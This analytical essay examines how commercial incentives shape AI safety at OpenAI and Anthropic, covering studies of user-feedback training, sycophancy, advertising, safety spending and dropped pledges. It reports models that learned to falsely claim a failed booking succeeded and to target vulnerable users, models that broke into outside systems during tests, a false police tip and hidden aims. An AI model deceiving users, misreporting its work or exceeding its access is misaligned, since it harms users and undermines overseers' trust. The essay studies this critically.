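Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using other models to play the users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking system returned an error. Users gave poor ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, the model learned to encourage harmful habits, such as drug use, when users wanted encouragement. Before training,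 the model had behaved well in nearly all the settings.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in the second setting vulnerable to this kind of encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, but still gave everyone else sensible advice. Two percent of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 24 million people.

Safeguards worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned subtler ways to steer users away from booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training on user ratings.

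These results show what can happen, but not how often it happens in real products. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and the models, Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2, are small and badly outdated. The researchers expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, because the ratings cause the problem. Newer models might also be better at resisting it, and this experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

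In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between two messages and explained their choice. Training made the models more likely to produce the winning messages, and one version also taught them to predict the audience's comments.

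The table gives the results for that version. An untrained model would win half of its contests against itself. The last two columns show the share of messages that misrepresented the product (in sales) or contained disinformation (in elections and social media).

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
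| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter, although its posts became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches became less truthful but hardly more persuasive. The paper's opening summary also pairs some gains and harms from different training runs, such as Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes and Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

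Most of the results still point the same way, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. The experiment therefore suggests that competing for an audience often makes a small model somewhat less truthful, though both models tested are far weaker than those on sale now.

### What users prefer, and what it does to them

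If people disliked sycophantic models, companies would have little reason to build them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do with 2,405 people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured sycophancy in 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had answered yes. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

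In the most realistic of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. Half got a version told to treat their behaviour as justified, and half got one told to treat it as unjustified. Those who talked to the first, sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated its answers 9% higher for quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

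This looks like a direct commercial incentive, with two caveats. People preferred a model that took their side to one that criticized them, but the experiment had no neutral version, and they might like a balanced adviser just as much. The researchers also asked people whether they would return but didn't observe whether they did, and someone who loses a friend after following a chatbot's bad advice may stop using it.

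For their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash between March and August 2025. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the 49% figure may not apply to today's products. The findings about people's preferences should stay relevant for longer.

Heavy use could harm people even if the answers are honest. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment in which researchers at OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

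In one experiment, people who used ChatGPT longer each day ended up lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign people different amounts of time. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, although the analysis adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start. The experiment also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

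The study assigned the type of voice at random, so it provides better evidence about the effect of design. People with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. The more expressive design therefore increased use, even though everyone had the same daily task. Among people who spent equal time, those with the engaging voice were less dependent on the chatbot than those with text. But this comparison leaves out any harm that the voice causes by making people talk longer. All participants used GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026.

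### Models with instructions to favour sponsors

A 2026 study, *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, deals with advertising more directly. Addison Wu and colleagues gave models instructions that put a company's interests in conflict with the user's. Most of the models favoured the company in many tests. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of cases. When the user had already chosen something else, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored option 94% of the time.

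In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had about 2,000 people choose a book through either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. When the chatbot had instructions to promote sponsored books, 61% of people picked one, compared with 22% of those who saw sponsored books placed in search results. Most people didn't notice that the chatbot was steering them, and a "sponsored" label made little difference.

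Both studies show why advertisers would pay to influence a chatbot's answers, and why users would find that influence hard to detect. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so the results can't show that any company gives its chatbot such instructions. Companies have also released newer models since the studies.

### Advertising rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

The rules that OpenAI published with its ad test address this worry. The company said it would keep advertisers from influencing answers, keep ads away from sensitive subjects, not sell conversations to advertisers, and not show ads to people under 18. It can use a conversation to choose an ad, but users can turn off personalized ads. OpenAI also said it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

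Most of these rules limit what an advertiser can do. They offer less protection against advertising's effect on the product as a whole, because OpenAI could keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers and still train it in ways that bring people back more often. Only the promise about time spent addresses that broader effect, and it doesn't cover how often people return. A person who opens ChatGPT four times a day for two minutes each time may see more ads than someone who opens it once for ten minutes.

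Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026, in *Claude is a space to think*. It ruled out ads beside conversations with Claude, sponsored links, and paid product placement in Claude's answers. Its main argument was that ads would reward Anthropic for longer and more frequent conversations, while the most useful conversation may be short. It said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to change this policy.

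Going without ads is easier for Anthropic, which has no large free audience to show them to. OpenAI would give up much more revenue, about $24 billion a year by 2030 in the middle estimate. Anthropic's policy still protects its users, even if it also suits its business.

### Whether business customers remove the incentive

Selling to businesses removes the direct reward for holding people's attention. An employer that pays per token wants its staff to finish their work, and can switch to another supplier if the bill grows faster than the results. Usage fees bring in about four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue, so most of its business works this way.

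Part of the incentive shifts to Anthropic's business customers, though. A company that puts Claude inside its own shopping assistant or companion app may want its users to stay longer or spend more. El and Zou's sales experiment is closer to this situation than to an ordinary chat with Claude. Anthropic can restrict such uses in its terms, but it also earns more when the app is popular.

Sycophancy can also appear in office work. A manager may prefer an agent that praises a weak plan, and an agent may report that a task is finished when it isn't, much like the booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained. Programmers discover such problems quickly, but a mistake in a legal memo or a market forecast may not surface for months, and until then the flattering agent looks like the better product.

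Cheng and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and other models before ChatGPT had ads, and the GPT-4o update came ten months before the first ad. Sycophancy therefore doesn't require advertising. But advertising can strengthen an incentive that any company has if it judges a model by whether people like the answers.

### Warning signs an outsider can check

Researchers, journalists and regulators can do most of the following without a company's help.

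| What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Ask the same questions from opposite points of view, before and after an update | The answers follow the user's opinion more often than before |
| Describe different users to the model, including lonely or easily influenced ones | Vulnerable users get worse advice |
| Ask the same shopping questions on plans with and without ads | Advertisers' products appear more often in the answers on plans with ads |
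| Record how conversations end | The model more often tries to continue after the user has what they came for |
| Count the tokens used on a fixed set of tasks | Use rises but the success rate doesn't |
| Read the test results published with each model | The company leaves out sycophancy, or sets no score that would stop a release |
| Read the company's prospectus and executive pay rules | Bonuses depend on daily users or time spent |

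The tests need enough questions. Suppose a model agrees with the user on 50% of 500 questions before an update and 58% afterwards. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference, but with only 50 questions it easily could. The second check matters because an average over all users would have hidden the problem in the experiment where 2% of users were vulnerable.

A single warning sign proves little. A follow-up question may be what a user needs, and a product may appear more often because it has improved. Comparing plans with and without ads is probably the most informative check, since a company that keeps its promise should give the same recommendations on both. Testers would have to use the same model with no stored history and repeat each question many times, because answers vary even when nothing has changed.

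Outsiders can't check how much user ratings count in training, or whether a company chose a version that brought more people back over one that gave better advice. OpenAI explained this for a single update, after the public had noticed a problem with it. If OpenAI published the same information for every major release, including its A/B test results, others could judge whether it still overrules its testers when the numbers are favourable.

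## Judging the effect on safety spending and commitments

If investors' expectations crowd out safety, we would expect OpenAI and Anthropic to spend a smaller share of their resources on safety as their valuations rise, and to drop promises that could cost them revenue. Both have loosened or dropped such promises. It is much harder to tell whether the share spent on safety has fallen, because neither company seems to have published comparable figures for two dates.

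### What outsiders can measure

| Measure | Best public information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September; neither company regularly reports how many work on safety | Many people do both safety and other work |
| Computing power | About 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July | The company decides what counts as safety |
| Money | No yearly figure from either company | Accounting rules don't require one |
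| Publications | Risk reports, and test results for major models | A count says nothing about quality |
| Outside access | Evaluators working inside both companies | The companies set the terms |
| Written commitments | Each company's safety policy | The company can rewrite it |

US accounting rules require a listed company to report its total research spending, which includes safety researchers' salaries, but not how much of that total it spent on safety.

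Former employees sometimes supply missing figures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the long-term dangers of AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. This was one person's count, and OpenAI might have defined the group differently. Counting papers is also becoming less useful, because AI now does part of the research. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its models increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research.

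### What the companies disclose about computing

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI models took about 12%. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in which the company proposes letting the public track how AI developers divide their computing.

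Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If research took between half and four-fifths of that, and the July week was typical, safety computing cost roughly $1.2 billion to $1.9 billion a year, or 2% to 3% of revenue. This estimate excludes salaries, which may be a large part of total safety spending.

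In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest research adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that it won't pass this cost on to customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the system covers $1 billion of computing, it costs about $200 million, but OpenAI hasn't said how much it covers, so the figure doesn't show what share of its computing goes to safety. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and no safety budget would include the cost of that pause.

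### Why spending can rise while its share falls

Anthropic's computing costs have grown about fourfold a year since 2023. Suppose a company's research computing grows that fast while its safety computing triples each year.

| Year | Research computing | Safety computing | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 million | $60 million | 15% |
| 2 | $1.6 billion | $180 million | 11% |
| 3 | $6.4 billion | $540 million | 8% |
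| 4 | $25.6 billion | $1.6 billion | 6% |

The company could truthfully announce that it had increased safety spending 27-fold even though safety's share had fallen by more than half. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's actual share may have risen.

Whether the dollar amount or the share matters more depends on the kind of safety work. A fixed set of tests costs about the same however much the company spends on research, so the dollar amount matters more for those. If every research agent needs monitoring, the cost of safety grows with the research, so the share is the better guide. Anthropic warns that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

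Raising safety's share of research computing means taking computers from other work. If Anthropic doubled that share to 12% by using machines that now serve customers, it would lose roughly $4 billion to $16 billion of yearly revenue, assuming those machines are fully used. Taking the machines from its other research would cut that research's computing by about 6%. With computing growing fourfold a year, the other researchers would reach any given level of capacity 17 days later than they otherwise would. A company worried about its next quarterly results would much rather take the machines from other research than from serving customers.

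*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the same two sources from a regulator's point of view. Taking computing power from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from research delays those capabilities and gives safety researchers more time, but customers also wait longer for better models. In Gan's main example, customers give up computing power mostly in the early years, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Cutting capability research as well improves these results by no more than one percentage point. The exact percentages are unreliable because nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces danger. But if Gan is roughly right, the most useful extra safety spending would come out of current sales, where investors would notice it first.

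Better records would make these effects easier to judge. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job and publish how much compute goes to each purpose. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to check a large cut in capability research. But if they mean six percentage points, the error would be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share.

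### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over four years.

The promise was much smaller than a fifth of all OpenAI's computing, which is how many people understood it. Suppose OpenAI had 100 machines in 2023 and set aside 20. If its total then tripled every year, which is roughly how fast You says its computing costs have grown, those 20 would be less than 1% of the total in the fourth year.

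The team apparently didn't get even that. In May 2024, *Fortune* reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to getting 20%. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after both of its leaders had resigned. OpenAI later told US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. It doesn't seem to have published figures showing whether it is keeping the pledge on that reading.

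If *Fortune*'s sources are right, OpenAI didn't keep a specific promise, and Jan Leike, who co-led the safety team, was well placed to explain why. He complained about OpenAI's "shiny products" and said the team had struggled to get computing power. But he didn't say that investors had asked for anything, and the shortfall built up over months, so its timing can't be matched to a funding round. Computing power was also scarce throughout the company, and the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, which probably hurt the team's standing. The case is good evidence that products took priority over safety research, but it does little to show that investors were the cause.

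### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards they require. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

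OpenAI reasons that strict safeguards at one company do little good if customers can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But the least careful developer then influences everyone's standards. If one company drops its safeguards to 40 on some scale of strictness, a second can go from 80 to 41 and still be "more protective". The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met.

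OpenAI announced the clause 15 days after SoftBank agreed to its $40 billion investment, but timing alone is weak evidence that the investment led to it. OpenAI changed a rule rather than breaking one, and the only reason it gave was competition. Anthropic had put a similar exception in its own policy by October 2024. Two companies with different investors wrote much the same clause, so competition is enough to explain it.

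### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, promised that if the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would stop training more capable ones until the safeguards caught up. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise with what *anthropic has solved alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes as flexible "public goals".

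In *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to *Time* by saying that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, and that promises binding only Anthropic made little sense while competitors raced ahead. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that Anthropic also argues in the new policy that some future safeguards may be impossible unless the whole industry acts together. Anthropic now promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, with room for outside review. Outsiders can easily tell whether a report is late, but publishing one costs Anthropic far less than stopping a training run.

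Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the promise with Anthropic's valuations. The promise was in place when the company was worth $4 billion and still in place at $183 billion, but was gone at $380 billion. This is less damning than it looks, because Anthropic's valuation had only gone up. A change at any time would have come at a record valuation, and Anthropic had already kept the promise through a 45-fold increase.

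The funding round closed on 12 February, twelve days before Anthropic changed the rule. Investors therefore paid while the promise to pause was still formally in force, though they may have known that Anthropic was about to drop it. Nobody has published a document that gives money as the reason for the change. Anthropic rewrote the rule before it had to choose between obeying and breaking it, so nobody can tell whether it would have paused.

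Events in the same week provide some evidence against a purely financial explanation. The US Department of War was pressing Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department labelled the company a national security risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic is still fighting the label in court and warns that the label could deter other customers. Anthropic was willing to lose revenue to keep some limits in the same week that it gave up another. But a pause would have cost far more than the government contracts, so the two decisions aren't directly comparable.

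Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and that fits the evidence well. But Anthropic's investors influence how much falling behind would hurt it. A company that had raised less money and signed smaller computing contracts could have kept the promise more easily. Anthropic may also have had a legal motive, since it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus by 1 June, and breaking a promise to pause could lead to shareholder suits. No public evidence shows that this legal risk influenced the decision.

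### The statement and the resignations

On 18 November 2026, the day Anthropic priced its IPO, a statement came out calling it "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized the statement. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signers object that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

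Anthropic's prospectus supports the first complaint. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that self-improving AI is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The signatures are weaker evidence, because some signers want stricter safety rules and others want AI to develop faster, so they can't all have meant the same thing by "not safe".

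Anthropic answers such criticism with its usual argument against stopping alone. Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks on its own. That was more than he expected but much less than the old promise could have required.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got much more public attention. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* quotes Coxon, a researcher, as warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, shared some of this concern. He put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

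Some people suspected that the resignation was a publicity stunt before the IPO, because talk of dangerous AI also makes a company's products sound powerful. The State of AI calls the suspicion fair but finds the theory unconvincing. US securities law restricts what a company can say publicly while it prepares an IPO, so staging a resignation would have been a strange risk.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier, which gives some support to its claim about slowing down.

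Robinson's criticism deserves particular weight because Robinson wrote the safety reports and would know what the company had left out of them. But a broken culture can have many causes. Industry insiders made the financial argument more directly to Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, saying that the race among companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. They were describing the whole industry, though, so their remarks can't show why one company changed one policy.

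### How failures cost a company money

Investors also have reasons to want safety. Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, says a misbehaving agent can hurt them through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers.

If a serious failure made customers cut their spending on Claude by 10% for a year, Anthropic would lose $8 billion of revenue at its October run rate. Its largest computing contracts are take-or-pay, so its costs would hardly fall and most of the $8 billion would come out of its cash. If safety work reduced the yearly chance of such a failure from 30% to 10%, it would save an average of $1.6 billion a year. That is about what Anthropic's safety computing seems to cost, so even an investor who cared only about money could approve of that budget.

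So far, safety incidents haven't visibly hurt sales at OpenAI or Anthropic. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's business sales still doubled that quarter. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and the company's run rate rose by 14% that month. Sales might have grown faster without these incidents. Neither incident did much damage to paying customers, who might react more strongly to a leak of their own data.

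Customers can also push a company to weaken its safety commitments. The Department of War punished Anthropic for its restrictions rather than for a failure. Enforcing ordinary rules also loses revenue when a company closes the accounts of customers who break them, and that safety expense never appears in a budget.

### The prospectus's warnings and the limits of insurance

Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, which Mills compares with 15,600 in Facebook's (now Meta's) IPO filing. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and discloses that four of its models got into outside companies' systems without permission during security tests. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company describing its safeguards as "incomplete" and possibly outdated. Nolan adds that models are getting better at hiding their aims, so the company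 may become less able to measure their alignment.

Long warnings aren't evidence of caution, because they protect a company from investors who might later claim that nobody told them, and a careless company with good lawyers could write the same pages. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) describes a more informative passage about money. It reports that Anthropic may delay, restrict or cancel a release after testing, and that the company warns investors this could weaken its competitive position. That warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that a delay surprised them.

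Insurers normally charge less when a customer takes precautions. A factory with sprinklers gets a cheaper policy than one without, so the owner has a reason to install them before any fire. This could work for moderate losses from AI, such as when an agent deletes a customer's records. But Anthropic warns that "no single insurer", and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic incident. If nobody sells that insurance, an AI company can't get a lower premium for it by being more careful.

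### Regulators and outside evaluators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It has since demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

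The FTC is relying on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the ban on such practices, but it can impose an order and seek fines if the company violates the order. The inquiry could therefore matter more for the requirements it leads to than for any immediate penalty. Like the threat of shareholder suits, it also gives companies a reason to make fewer promises.

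Outside evaluators reduce the need to rely on companies' promises. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). These groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

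Anthropic's plan to have outside evaluators monitor figures such as its computing split is real progress on measurement, because somebody other than the company could check the 6%. But METR has less power than a bank examiner, who works for an authority that can restrict or close the bank. METR can only publish what it finds and hope that customers, investors or the government react. Six people also can't follow everything that 5,300 employees and a much larger number of agents do.

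### Harm to people outside the company

Customers can leave, employees can resign and shareholders can sell, but somebody who has never used Claude or ChatGPT can do none of these things. ABC News reports that in July a Claude model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. The police weren't buying anything from Anthropic in that exchange, so they couldn't respond by canceling an order, and neither could anyone the tip might have led them to suspect.

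A company's financial incentive to prevent harm depends on how much of the harm it would pay for. Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents an average of $500 million of harm a year, so it is worth the cost to society. But if the disaster would cost the company only $20 billion in lawsuits and lost sales, the safeguard saves the company an average of just $100 million a year, and its shareholders would be better off without it. The company would have to bear at least $60 billion of the damage for the safeguard to pay for itself.

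No court could close this gap for the worst disasters, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Anthropic's shares were worth about $2.3 trillion on 4 December, so its shareholders would bear at most a little over a tenth of the damage from a $20 trillion disaster. A high valuation helps somewhat, because it gives shareholders more to lose. The incentive to avoid disasters is weakest at a company that is nearly out of cash, because its owners collect the profits if a gamble works and have little left to lose if it doesn't.

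Large pension funds are a partial exception. They own shares in nearly every listed company, so a disaster that damaged the whole economy would cost them far more than their Anthropic shares are worth. That gives them good reason to want caution, but outside shareholders have almost no power at Anthropic as long as the founders agree with each other.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus covers harms only where they might become a cost to Anthropic. With the charity Oxfam, he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing text. Anthropic caused none of these harms, and the Dutch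 case involved a much older kind of software. But the examples do show that when the injured person isn't a customer, that person tends to bear the loss rather than the company. Chakravorti also found that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to consider "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But only shareholders can sue over this duty, so the people it is meant to protect can't enforce it. Delaware law also requires the company to report regularly on how it has served those people. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures describe effort more than results, and wants the company to publish a "Public Risk Statement" on who checks its AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule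 it.

US law goes further for nuclear plants. Their owners must buy private insurance, and if an accident at one plant costs more than its insurance covers, all the owners contribute to a common fund, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to want the others to run their plants safely. AI companies have no such arrangement, so Anthropic would pay nothing towards the damage if an OpenAI model caused a disaster.
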